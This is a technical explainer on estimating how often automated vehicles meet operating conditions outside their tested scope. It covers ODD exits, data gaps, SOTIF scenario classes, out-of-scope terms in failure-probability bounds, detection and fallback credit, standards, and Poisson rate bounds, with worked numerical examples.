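# Estimating the Likelihood of Unseen Operating Conditions for Automated Driving Safety Cases

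## What counts as an unseen operating condition

An unseen operating condition is one that an automated vehicle's designers did not plan for, or one that they planned for but that is missing from their recorded data. Makers test the vehicle mostly under the limited set of conditions in which it drives itself. They then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. Because the tests cover only part of what happens on roads, the safety case also needs an estimate of how often the vehicle will encounter unseen conditions.

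On 20 April 2026, an empty robotaxi operated by the American company Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio, Texas, where the speed limit was 40 mph. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and drove on at reduced speed, according to a filing with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, by its own count in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026). At that volume, a condition that occurs on one trip in a million occurs about once every two weeks, so "rarely" is too vague an estimate of how often to expect it. A better estimate requires first defining what to count, because people use "unseen" for several different events.

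### The operational design domain and the safety case

An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the written set of conditions under which it should work. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the definition from the engineering body SAE, which the car industry commonly accepts. It covers environment, geography, time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road and traffic. A made-up ODD serves as an example below: city streets inside a mapped area, speeds up to 60 km/h, day and night, and rain up to 10 mm an hour.

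Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe how engineers build a safety case from the top down, starting with safety requirements for the whole vehicle. Engineers then work out how each learned component, such as a pedestrian detector, could contribute to a hazard. They set requirements for that component and check that it meets them in the specified environment, under stated assumptions. The result holds for the operational design domain (ODD), but Hodge and colleagues warn against assuming that the safety guarantees still hold when the vehicle is outside it.

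A narrower ODD leaves less to prove. However, *Towards an Operational Design Domain That Supports the Safety Argumentation* states that to complete the safety case, its makers must also ensure that the system will not leave its ODD. The question now matters outside research too, because the rules for driverless vehicles that a United Nations forum adopted in June 2026 also rest on a safety case, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

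### SOTIF and its four classes of scenario

A vehicle can cause harm even when every part works as built. The standard for such hazards is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), published in 2022. It addresses risk from gaps in the specification and from sensors or software that perform too poorly for the situation. It does not cover component faults, which fall under ISO 26262, or cybersecurity threats.

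Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the supplier Bosch, use a road sign to explain the chain of causes. A car encounters a sign that means stop, but the sign's design was not in the training data. The sign is the triggering condition. It exposes a weakness in the neural network, which fails to recognise the sign, and the car may drive through. If the network happens to mistake the new sign for another sign that also means stop, the car still stops, so a condition can be entirely new to the vehicle and harmless.

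SOTIF sorts scenarios into four classes by these two distinctions, known or unknown and hazardous or not. A scenario here is a sequence of scenes, each a snapshot of the road, the weather and the other road users. Engineers have found in testing that low sun can blind a camera, so that scenario is known and hazardous. The misread but harmless stop sign was unknown and not hazardous. Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, describe the goal as making the unknown hazardous class as small as possible. They also point out that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk (the risk that remains after all safety measures) but no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are.

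"Known" in this scheme refers to what the developers know, not what the vehicle's software has learned or what the ODD permits. For example, a developer may know that wheelchair users go out in snow but have no footage of it.

### Three events that go by one name

An ODD exit happens when the vehicle operates outside its written limits. Under the made-up ODD above, a cloudburst of 25 mm an hour causes an exit, however well the cameras perform in it. Because exits depend on the wording of the ODD, rewording it can add or remove them even if the weather stays the same. According to NHTSA's report, Waymo narrowed its approved scope of operation after the San Antonio flood to exclude more conditions with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. The change excluded conditions that had apparently been in scope on the morning of the flood.

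A data gap is a condition that the ODD allows but the recorded data do not represent. For example, the developers may have thousands of hours of driving in rain and thousands in darkness, but hardly any in rain and darkness on a street with tram rails. How many examples are enough to represent a condition is a matter of judgement, so an estimator should state the rule, such as treating a condition as a gap if it appears in fewer than 20 separate drives. Otherwise, two people can report very different gaps from the same records.

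Other unseen conditions are of kinds that nobody listed. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of the electric scooter, which nobody foresaw as a road user. Many object detection datasets lack it, and a detector would generally classify its rider as a pedestrian. A vehicle can easily meet an unlisted kind of condition while still counting as inside the ODD. If the rain is light, the speed is legal and the street is on the map, every written limit holds. The recordings may already contain the condition under the wrong label.

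In enough detail, every moment on the road is new, so how much counts as unseen depends on how finely the list of kinds divides conditions. Abrecht and colleagues observe that at the level of pixels the possible combinations are practically infinite, so an ODD can only be a coarse description. Three properties with five values each give 125 kinds of condition, and a log of a million one-minute stretches could well contain all of them. Ten properties with five values each give 9,765,625 kinds, and the same log can contain at most about a tenth of them, although the road is the same. An estimate of how often unseen kinds occur is therefore meaningful only for a specified list.

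### The world, the ODD and the model

Hodge and colleagues draw nested regions. The largest, W, is everything the system could possibly experience. W contains C, the ODD, and C contains M, the approximation of the ODD that a machine-learning model has formed from its training data. M has holes, which they label B.

The paper's example is a traffic-sign detector in a European car. A Chinese traffic sign lies in W but outside C, because the developers built the car for the European market. A rare European sign that occurs in only a few training images lies in C but outside M, because the ODD includes it and the model may never have learned it. A sign in the holes B does appear in the training images, but the developers tuned the training for the best overall score and the model failed to learn it.

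The Chinese sign is an ODD exit and the rare European sign is a data gap. A hole of type B differs from both because the data for it exist. Developers should look for it through ordinary testing on signs they already have, since counting missing data will not find it. It still matters for the safety case, but an estimator who treats it as an unseen condition will propose collecting more data where the data were sufficient. Unlisted kinds have no region of their own in the drawing and can occur anywhere in W, because the drawing shows what the ODD and the model cover, not what people have thought of.

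For a vehicle at level 5, the top of SAE's scale of driving automation, the ODD is the whole world and C equals W. Such a vehicle cannot leave its ODD, so unseen conditions that would count as exits for a vehicle with a narrower ODD count as data gaps instead.

Hodge and colleagues use "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for inputs outside the ODD and also for inputs inside it that the model does not cover. Reserving the term for inputs unlike the training data is safer, because such inputs can occur inside the ODD and familiar ones can occur outside it. A car driving at 65 km/h when its ODD ends at 60 has left the ODD, but its camera images look much like those at 58. A rare sign that the ODD permits is OOD for the detector even though the vehicle is well inside its ODD.

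### Conditions in the world and data from the sensors

The word "distribution" hides a further confusion. Abrecht and colleagues separate the ODD distribution, which describes how often weather, road features and road users of various sorts occur, from the sensor data distribution, which describes how often particular pixels or laser points arrive at the computer. There is one ODD distribution and a separate sensor data distribution for each sensor. The second kind depends on the first through the sensor:

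p(x) = Σ p(x | w) · P(w), summed over all conditions w.

Here P(w) is how often condition w occurs, and p(x | w) is how often the sensor delivers data x when w occurs. A change in either term changes p(x). A worn lens or a camera from another manufacturer changes p(x | w) but not P(w), while a wetter climate changes P(w).

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for an estimate. Suppose it rains in 10% of driving hours, and a camera delivers blurred images 2% of the time in dry weather and 40% of the time in rain. Blurred images then make up 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8% of the total. If the lens wears and the two rates rise to 6% and 44%, the share becomes 9.8%, even though the vehicle meets rain as often as before. If the lens doesn't wear but rain doubles to 20% of hours, the share becomes 9.6%. Nobody could tell from the share of blurred images alone whether the lens had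 worn or rain had become more frequent.

A new operating condition can also produce a familiar-looking image. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, 2025) treats the sensor as a function that turns a real scene into an observed sample. Such a function can turn two different scenes into nearly the same sample. For example, a street under five centimetres of water and a street under fifty can both look like a flat, reflecting surface from the front of a car, but only the first is passable. No score computed from the image alone can reveal the difference, but a depth gauge or a flood warning might.

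It matters whether a safety case refers to the real-world distribution of operating conditions or to a sample from it, and developers only ever have a sample. Abrecht and colleagues note that a sample can miss parts of the real distribution, and that this is most troublesome when rare events together have a non-negligible probability.

### New objects, new light

Novelty comes in two main forms. Semantic novelty is a new kind of thing, such as a scooter, or an aeroplane on the carriageway. Covariate shift is a change in how the inputs look but not in what they mean. The usual example is a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. In the notation of Hodge and colleagues, where x is the input and y is its correct label, covariate shift changes p(x) but not p(y | x). In a semantic shift, a new class of label may appear or the definition of an existing one may change, as when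 a developer decides that scooter riders no longer count as pedestrians.

Hodge and colleagues list causes of covariate shift in both the environment and the vehicle itself. These include more rain or fog than the designers anticipated, blurred cameras, loosening sensor mounts, and use of a car in a country it was not meant for.

Schmidt and colleagues add that semantic novelty usually occupies a small part of an otherwise ordinary image, while covariate shift affects the whole image. The two can also occur together, which they tested by adding artificial fog to Lost and Found, an existing dataset. Differences in duration also matter when measuring exposure (how often a condition is encountered, per hour, per kilometre or per trip). At ten frames a second, a single hour-long spell of fog fills 36,000 camera frames, whereas a strange object may pass in three seconds and fill 30. Counting frames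 would therefore give one spell of fog more weight than a thousand strange objects. It is better to count fog in hours and strange objects in encounters than to combine them in a single figure for "unfamiliar frames", which measures neither properly.

Both forms of novelty depend on the data. Schmidt and colleagues give the example of a model trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images without bad weather. Fog is a corner case for that model until the training set includes foggy images. The researchers also criticise definitions based on what people find difficult. They note that one earlier taxonomy classifies a traffic jam as an anomaly, although existing BMW and Daimler systems that drive without constant supervision operate only in traffic jams. Danger and novelty need separate estimates, because a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car is dangerous but is also one of the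 best-known scenarios in the field.

### When the ODD comes from data

So far the ODD has been something that people write. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, reverse the order and compute the ODD from recordings. Each recorded condition becomes a point whose coordinates are measured quantities such as speed or altitude. Around each point i the method places a bell-shaped function αᵢ, which equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any other condition it combines these values into one affinity:

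α = 1 − (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)(1 − α₃)…

A condition is inside the ODD if α reaches a threshold, and outside if it does not.

Suppose rain is the only variable, with two records at 0 and 2 mm an hour, bells with a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of 0.5. At 1 mm an hour each bell contributes 0.61, so α = 1 − 0.39² = 0.85. This is above the threshold, so the condition is inside even though no record contains it. At 4 mm an hour α is 0.14, so the condition is outside. In the actual method, the width of the bells depends on the spacing of the records. The engineers choose in advance what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude wrongly, then set the threshold using recorded conditions they held back.

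"Outside" therefore means "too far from anything on record". A written ODD separates ODD exits from data gaps, but this method treats them as the same event. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, for which they knew the true ODD. More than 99% of the test points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But with a 10% allowance for wrong exclusions, it recognised only 59% of the valid test points for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance, because the recorded states do not cover large parts of the true ODD. These percentages are shares of test points, half of which were spread evenly over slightly widened parameter ranges, so they do not measure exposure in flying time.

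The method merges repeated records before it draws the boundary, so a condition that occurred ten thousand times shapes the region no more than one that occurred once. The boundary therefore shows where the records lie, but estimating how often conditions occur requires another source. The 10% budget also means that up to one valid condition in ten may fall outside the boundary even when there is nothing new on the road, so an observed rate of "outside" needs to be compared with that baseline first. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that dense data do not make a condition safe, since an unsafe condition in the records stays inside the boundary. Engineers can supply points they know to be unsafe and the method will exclude them, but it does not guarantee that it will exclude unsafe regions nobody supplied. A space of speeds and rain rates also has no coordinate for a scooter, so the method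 misses unlisted kinds of conditions, just as a written ODD does.

Christensen and colleagues offer the computed region as one piece of evidence alongside the experts' ODD, which seems the right use for it. If the written ODD is kept, an exit and a data gap cannot coincide, because a gap lies inside the ODD by definition. Unlisted kinds can coincide with either. Suppose, again with invented figures, that in 10,000 hours a fleet spends 40 hours in ODD exits and 60 hours in data gaps, and that unlisted kinds take up 15 of those 60 hours. The out-of-scope probability, meaning the probability that the system is operating outside the conditions its tests cover, is 100 in 10,000, or 1%. Adding all three figures would count the 15 hours twice and give 1.15%.

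The three events leave different kinds of evidence, so they need different estimates. In the table, a monitor is an on-board component that raises an alarm when conditions or inputs look unfamiliar or out of bounds, and the unseen mass is the total probability of all the kinds of condition that do not appear in the recorded sample.

| Event | What people can observe | Kind of estimate |
|---|---|---|
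| ODD exit | Time or distance beyond a written limit, where somebody measures the quantity (rain rate, speed, position) | Frequency of exceeding the limit, from driving and weather records |
| Data gap | Permitted conditions with few or no records; sensor data unlike the training data; monitor alarms, some of them false | Exposure to the thinly recorded conditions, with help from models of sensor data and from alarm counts corrected for errors |
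| Unlisted kind | Nothing beforehand; afterwards, the first sighting and the number of kinds seen only once | Unseen mass, from counts of rare kinds |

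## Deciding which probability the safety case needs

An estimate of how often a vehicle meets unseen conditions matters to a safety case only if some claim in the argument depends on its value. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) derives such a claim, a bound on the probability of a dangerous failure. The bound has a separate term for the out-of-scope probability, so an engineer can calculate how much of the permitted risk unseen conditions use up.

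### Counting every out-of-scope use as a failure

The paper's example is a component that determines whether a camera image shows a stop sign, for use on public streets in Germany. A dangerous failure happens when the component misses a stop sign in the image without warning that it may be wrong. The target is a failure probability of at most 0.002, at a confidence level of 0.9999.

Let p be the out-of-scope probability. The probability of a dangerous failure then splits into two parts:

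P(unsafe) = P(failure | in scope) × (1 − p) + P(failure | out of scope) × p

Testers can estimate the in-scope failure probability from a representative sample of German stop-sign images. They cannot do the same outside the scope, because the possible inputs are endless and nobody has a representative sample of them. Kläs and colleagues therefore assume the worst and set P(failure | out of scope) to 1:

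P(unsafe) ≤ P(failure | in scope) × (1 − p) + p

The paper uses p = 0.0005, which a manufacturer might estimate from fleet data on where its vehicles have been and from how often sign designs have changed. This probability covers a car crossing into France, Germany redesigning its stop sign, and new kinds of road user appearing in the background. Only the trip to France is an ODD exit, so p includes all three events that the previous section separated.

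Setting the right-hand side equal to the target and solving gives the failure probability that the component may still have inside its scope:

(0.002 − 0.0005) / (1 − 0.0005) ≈ 0.0015

Unseen conditions take up a quarter of the budget. To pass with 100,000 test images, the component must therefore have fewer than about 106 misses, whereas the limit would be 149 if p were zero.

The budget shrinks quickly as p approaches the target. The table shows how many test images the component would have to get right in a row to support the remaining allowance at the same confidence level. The number is roughly 9.2 divided by the allowance.

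| Out-of-scope probability p | Left for in-scope failures | Images in a row without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0020 | 4,600 |
| 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 6,100 |
| 0.0015 | 0.0005 | 18,400 |
| 0.0019 | 0.0001 | 92,000 |
| 0.0020 or more | Nothing | No number is enough |

Once p exceeds 0.002, the bound exceeds the target even for a component that never fails in scope. More testing on German stop signs cannot help, because it only reduces uncertainty about the in-scope failure term, which may already be zero. The fleet in the previous section's invented example spent 1% of its hours out of scope, which is five times this target.

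Other errors count against the same budget. Kläs and colleagues assume that every wrong label hides a dangerous failure, so if one test image in a thousand is mislabeled, they subtract another 0.001. That leaves 0.0005 for failures that the test can reveal. In this example, wrong labels use up twice as much of the budget as unseen conditions.

The worst-case assumption is often far too pessimistic. A sign reader, for example, works about as well just above the ODD's top speed as just below it. If a maker can name such a condition and collect representative data in it, the maker should test there, and the condition then no longer counts towards p. The assumption is also too strict for the vehicle as a whole. If a target allows one injury crash in a million hours and every out-of-scope hour counts as a crash, p = 0.0005 gives a crash rate 500 times the target. The bound suits a component whose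 failures other parts of the vehicle can still catch, which is how the paper uses it.

### Giving credit for detection and fallback

A vehicle that detects it is out of scope can respond, so Kläs and colleagues multiply p by the share of out-of-scope cases that go undetected. In their example, half of the out-of-scope cases are trips outside Germany, and a satellite position check detects 99% of those. They count the other half as undetected, so the overall detection rate is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. This reduces the out-of-scope term from 0.0005 to about 0.00025.

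Their formula treats every detected case as safe. That is reasonable for a component whose job ends with a warning, but a vehicle still has to stop or hand over control. A version for the whole vehicle needs a second factor. Let s be the detection rate and m the probability that the fallback is safe once detection has happened. An out-of-scope case can then go wrong in two ways:

- The vehicle misses it, with probability 1 − s.
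- The vehicle detects it but the fallback goes wrong, with probability s × (1 − m).

These add up to 1 − s × m, so the out-of-scope term becomes p × (1 − s × m). With s = 0.9 and m = 0.99, it is 0.0005 × 0.109, or about 0.000055. The allowance for in-scope failures rises from 0.0015 to about 0.00195. Even the fleet with p = 1% could now meet the target, but with only about 0.0009 left for in-scope failures.

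Missed cases make up 0.00005 of the remaining 0.000055, and failed fallbacks make up the rest. A perfect fallback would therefore change little here. Raising s to 0.99 would reduce the term to about 0.00001.

The evidence for s has to come from out-of-scope conditions, and many monitors lack such evidence. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to justify a detection rate for advanced detectors that compare new inputs with familiar ones. Developers have enough in-scope data to measure how often such a detector raises a false alarm, but no representative sample of out-of-scope conditions to measure how many it detects. Kläs and colleagues recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence and giving them no credit in the calculation. Engineers can, however, test a position check or a rain gauge against a known limit. The section on monitor alarms covers how to measure detection rates.

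The evidence for m also has to come from relevant conditions. Stopping safely on a dry test track is weak evidence that a vehicle can stop safely in a flood, where the safest-looking place may be under water. The San Antonio robotaxi detected the water but drove on, which is evidence for s and against m.

The samples do not need to be enormous. If every trial succeeds, 29 independent trials support s ≥ 0.9 at 95% confidence, and 299 support m ≥ 0.99. The difficulty is making the trials representative, since 29 trials in cloudbursts do not show how a detector responds to snow.

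False alarms add a risk that the formula does not yet include. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the ISO 21448 example of automatic emergency braking. In that example, braking for no reason is a hazardous behaviour because the car behind may hit the braking car. An automated vehicle that stops on a motorway after a false alarm creates a similar danger.

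If f is the false-alarm rate in scope and m′ is the probability that a fallback is safe in ordinary conditions, the added term is (1 − p) × f × (1 − m′). With m′ = 0.99, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% adds 0.00001, which fits within the budget. A rate of 1% adds 0.0001, almost twice the 0.000055 that remains of the out-of-scope term after detection and fallback. At about 4.5%, false alarms cancel the benefit of detection. The real break-even point is probably lower, because the calculation assumes that every out-of-scope case the monitor handles would otherwise have ended in failure, when many would have ended harmlessly.

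### How safety arguments handle an exit

Published safety arguments contain claims that correspond to s and m, but they rarely contain p. For example, the University of York's *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the claim that a system is sufficiently safe into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about operation outside it. Version 1.1, from July 2026, mainly revises the verification stage, so the treatment of out-of-context operation is largely unchanged from 2022.

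That stage has six activities. The developers first describe the environment beyond the boundary and identify what could be hazardous there. They then have to show that the system recognises the boundary, crosses it safely in both directions, and has a strategy for minimising risk outside it. After verifying that strategy, they assemble the results into an argument.

The guidance is especially useful for finding failures that a single detection rate can hide. Developers have to examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. For each, they ask whether the system could recognise the situation too early, too late or wrongly, and whether it could keep an old answer for too long or too short a time. A monitor that always recognises heavy rain, but only after ten minutes, would have a perfect s if nobody set a time limit.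 Handing control to a person also takes time. Hawkins and colleagues cite a finding that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over. At 60 km/h, a car travels almost 600 metres in that time.

Vehicles also rarely measure the ODD's written limit directly. In one of the guidance's examples, a car uses its automatic wipers as a rain gauge and treats rapid wiping as the boundary, because the wipers reach that speed before the rain reaches the limit. This is cautious, but the vehicle will leave automated mode more often than the rain exceeds the limit.

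None of the six activities requires an estimate of how often exits happen. The guidance says that time spent driving autonomously outside the boundary should be limited or transient, but it sets no numerical limit.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm and colleagues, 2026) gives a smaller and more concrete argument for automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs on motorways and slip roads, with an ODD that excludes heavy snowfall. The top claim is that the truck causes no unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. The supporting claims are that the truck correctly determines the road type and the snowfall, that it classifies the situation as an ODD exit, and that this classification leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in a safe place.

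The researchers had to add the claim about the manoeuvre because the general framework they started from covered only detecting an exit. An argument built on that framework alone could have reached its conclusion without evidence that the truck does anything after detecting snow. They treat the omission as a sign that the framework needs improvement.

Loba and colleagues suggest checking the argument during operation by tracking the rate at which the truck misses heavy snow and the success rate of minimal risk manoeuvres. The miss rate is 1 − s for one condition. Measuring it requires an independent record of when heavy snow fell, because the truck's own log will not contain the snow it missed.

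Using the overall manoeuvre success rate as m could be misleading. Suppose trucks carry out 1,000 manoeuvres, of which 900 follow false alarms in good weather and succeed 99.9% of the time. The other 100 take place in heavy snow and succeed 90% of the time. The overall success rate is 98.9%, even though one manoeuvre in ten fails in heavy snow, the kind of condition it is meant to handle. A safety case should therefore report the two groups separately.

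Both arguments cover what happens if the vehicle leaves its ODD, but whether the resulting risk is acceptable still depends on p. A response that fails in 10.9% of exits may be good enough for a truck that meets unexpected heavy snow once in ten years, but far too poor for one that meets it every week.

The frequency of conditions plays a larger part in *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021), a safety case for perception components. It starts from a limit on the probability of a crash caused by misperception and divides this limit among hazardous driving situations, such as turning left in front of an oncoming car. For each situation, it multiplies three quantities: how often the situation occurs, how often the component makes a dangerous sequence of errors in it, and how often such a sequence ends in a crash.

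Error rates depend heavily on conditions such as rain or glare, so the argument divides each situation again by condition. It multiplies the error rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, then adds the results. The last category, the nominal case, covers everything outside the listed conditions. Its share is 1 minus the sum of the other shares.

The method needs both an upper and a lower bound on each condition's frequency because of this last step. Engineers use the upper bound on rain to avoid underestimating errors in rain. To find the share of nominal driving, they have to subtract the lower bounds, because subtracting the upper bounds would make that share too small.

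With invented figures, suppose that rain takes up 8% to 12% of the relevant driving and fog 0.5% to 1.5%, and that the two never occur together. The dangerous error rate is 0.001 in rain, 0.01 in fog and 0.0001 otherwise. The bound on the total is then:

0.12 × 0.001 + 0.015 × 0.01 + (1 − 0.08 − 0.005) × 0.0001 ≈ 0.00036

The three shares add up to 1.05 because each one is a conservative estimate. Fog accounts for the largest part of the total although it is the rarest condition, so narrowing the range for fog would help most. Using the upper bounds in the last term would have lowered the result by only about 1%. That difference would matter more for a component that makes most of its mistakes in ordinary weather.

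Salay and colleagues suggest getting the frequencies of rain and visibility conditions from weather bureaus, and those of other cars' colours and shapes from vehicle sales statistics. They warn that these frequencies vary by region and may depend on the driving situation. Lighting probably has little to do with whether a car is turning left, but rain is more common when the road is slippery.

Their argument also has a residual claim for crashes outside every listed pattern, which is the natural place for unseen conditions. As a possible basis for this claim, they mention a list of pre-crash scenarios from the US regulator NHTSA that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. This is weak support for an automated vehicle because the 0.6% is a share of crashes that human drivers had, and a neural network may make errors that no human driver makes. They note that using the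 figure means assuming that such data apply to automated vehicles. It would also need to be converted from a share of crashes to a probability before it could go into the bound.

### What standards and regulations ask for

Betschinske and colleagues report that ISO 21448 explicitly requires hazard analysis to go beyond the ODD, and that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios must meet the acceptance criteria. After release, the maker must monitor the vehicles in use, which includes checking whether its estimate of residual risk was accurate.

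None of this amounts to a required exit probability. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that none of the standard's clauses on evaluating hazards, finding triggering conditions and planning validation requires anyone to quantify risk. The initial evaluation leaves out exposure and depends only on whether severity and controllability are zero. The standard describes the "occurrence" of triggering conditions as the probability of encountering them in operation, and its diagrams show this as a factor in risk, but it never formally defines the term.

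A maker can therefore comply with these clauses using qualitative arguments. It needs numbers once it chooses a numerical criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm per hour. An annex to the standard shows one way to do this, in which the acceptable rate of harm is the rate of a hazardous behaviour multiplied by three probabilities: that the behaviour happens where it can do harm, that nobody can control the result, and that the harm is severe.

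Suppose, with invented numbers, that the acceptable rate of harm is 10⁻⁸ per hour and that each of the three probabilities is 0.1. The acceptable rate of the hazardous behaviour is then 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing at 95% confidence that the system meets this rate takes about 300,000 test hours without the behaviour, compared with 300 million hours to show the rate of harm directly. This reduction depends entirely on the three probabilities. If one of them is really 0.3, the test needs 900,000 hours.

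Putze and colleagues find three faults in the annex's calculation. Its probabilities omit some of the conditions they depend on. It covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several may lead to the same harm. It also uses field data for the three probabilities as if they were the same for every system. The paper's example is a truck that sheds plates of ice onto the road. How often an automated vehicle follows a truck depends on its ODD and the routes it chooses, and a system designed for traffic jams will follow trucks more often than one that avoids them.

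Their corrected version adds up every known chain from a triggering condition to harm:

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(harm | E, B, T)

Here T is a triggering condition, B a hazardous behaviour and E a hazardous event, meaning the moment when the hazard meets a situation in which it can cause harm. The frequency of an ODD exit can enter as P(T), for example as the probability of a cloudburst. However, the sum holds only if all harm comes from chains that the developers have identified, which Putze and colleagues state as an assumption. Unlisted kinds of condition violate this assumption, so an argument that uses the sum still needs a separate out-of-scope term, such as the one above.

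The other texts concern the safety argument more generally. Loba and colleagues cite UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, for indicators that test whether the claims in a safety case still hold, which the section on checking the estimate over time covers. They also describe ISO/PAS 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, which gives guidance on developing a structured argument over the system's whole life and notes that some operating conditions may undermine that argument. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. A person must supervise a level 2 system throughout, while a level 3 system drives itself but may ask a person to take over. A draft quoted by Betschinske and colleagues suggests about as much real-world test driving for level 3 systems as for level 2 systems. This suggestion sets no limit on exits.

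Regulators also rely on the safety argument. Loba and colleagues note that the European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 requires one for type approval, the official permission to sell a type of vehicle. Putze and colleagues note that UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires assessors to be competent in ISO 21448. They add that Germany accepts compliance with that standard as sufficient for a state-of-the-art safety assessment, so approval also lacks the numbers missing from the standard. The UN rules of June 2026 are also based on a safety case.

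None of these accounts includes a requirement for a probability of leaving the ODD. The evidence that no such requirement exists is strongest for ISO 21448, because Putze and colleagues examined its clauses for this kind of requirement. The evidence is much weaker for the other documents, since the papers cite them for different reasons. A maker should check the clauses on ODD exits in the edition that its approval authority uses. Even without a formal requirement, any safety case with a numerical target needs this probability.

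### What to fix before estimating

Whoever estimates p must first state whether it covers ODD exits, data gaps, unlisted kinds or all three, and whether an exit begins at the written limit or at the limit the vehicle uses, such as the speed of its wipers. They must also choose between counting exits and measuring time outside the ODD. If p is a share of time, a fleet with twenty 15-minute exits in 10,000 hours and a fleet with one five-hour exit in the same period both have p = 0.0005, but the first needs its fallback twenty times and the second only once. Since s and m describe the response to an exit, they fit a count of exits better than a share of time. The first fleet has 0.002 exits per hour, of which the vehicle fails to handle 0.002 × 0.109, or about 0.0002 per hour, safely.

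The estimate has to use the same unit as the target. At an average speed of 25 km/h, 0.002 exits per hour is 8 exits per 100,000 km. If a trip lasts 15 minutes, the same rate is one exit in 2,000 trips, or 250 exits a week for a fleet that makes half a million trips a week. In the stop-sign example, the failure probability applies to images that contain a stop sign, so p has to be the share of those images that are out of scope. A car that spends 0.05% of its time in France could have a very different share of its stop-sign images there, depending on whether it drives through towns or stays on the motorway.

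The probability also depends on the fleet and the period. Trucks on motorways and robotaxis in a city will meet different conditions even under the same written limits, and a change of routing can alter how often conditions occur without any change in the ODD. The period matters because conditions move away from the test data over time. Kläs and colleagues treat p as a function that grows as signs and streets change. If p rises steadily from 0.0001 to 0.0009 over a year, with an in-scope failure probability of 0.0015 and no credit for detection, the total passes the target of 0.002 halfway through the year and reaches 0.0024 at the end. The average p of 0.0005 would miss this, although it seems to fit the worked example. The safety case should therefore use the value at the end of the period, or set an earlier date for a new estimate.

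The last choice is the confidence level, which applies to the whole calculation. Betschinske and colleagues report a rule from ISO 21448 for combining two estimates. If their chances of being wrong are α₁ and α₂, the confidence in the combined result is at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). The same reasoning extends to more estimates, so a bound that uses p, s, m and an in-scope failure rate, each at 95% confidence, has a guaranteed confidence of only 80%. For 95% overall, each estimate could be made at 98.75% confidence, which raises the number of flawless trials from 29 to 42 for s and from 299 to 437 for m.

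There may be no such trial count for p. Kläs and colleagues say that a purely statistical estimate is usually impossible and that experts have to contribute judgement, which should be pessimistic enough to match the stated confidence level. The safety case should show which part of p came from records and which from judgement, because more driving data will reduce the uncertainty only in the part from records.

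## Estimating how often specified limits are exceeded

Records give the firmest estimates for named conditions with a measurable limit, such as rain above 10 mm an hour or another car cutting in closer than in any test. If a fleet has recorded several cases beyond the limit, an estimator can count them. If no recorded case reaches the limit, the estimator has to assume how quickly frequencies fall beyond the most extreme observation, and two reasonable assumptions can give estimates that differ by a factor of ten or more.

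### Rates, intervals and the bound after no events

The previous section had a fleet with twenty ODD exits in 10,000 hours, a rate of 0.002 an hour. Another 10,000 hours on the same roads might well bring 15 exits, or 26. The Poisson distribution describes this scatter. If the true rate is λ per hour, the probability of k events in T hours is:

P(k) = (λT)ᵏ · e^(−λT) / k!

*Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues, 2021) lists three conditions for using a Poisson model: one event must not make another more or less likely, the expected rate must stay constant, and two events must never happen at exactly the same moment.

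The 95% upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing as few events as were observed. For 10,000 hours, the bound is as follows.

| Exits in 10,000 hours | Estimated rate per hour | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.00030 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00047 |
| 4 | 0.0004 | 0.00092 |
| 20 | 0.0020 | 0.0029 |

The first row follows from the probability of no events in T hours, which is e^(−λT). This falls to 5% when λT is 3.0, so after T hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate λ is about 3/T. After 63 event-free hours, for example, the event could still occur as often as once every 21 hours. At 99% confidence the bound is 4.6/T. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 uses the same formula to set the distance a test must cover without hazardous behaviour, but it does not define a required confidence level, so the safety case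 has to state and justify its own.

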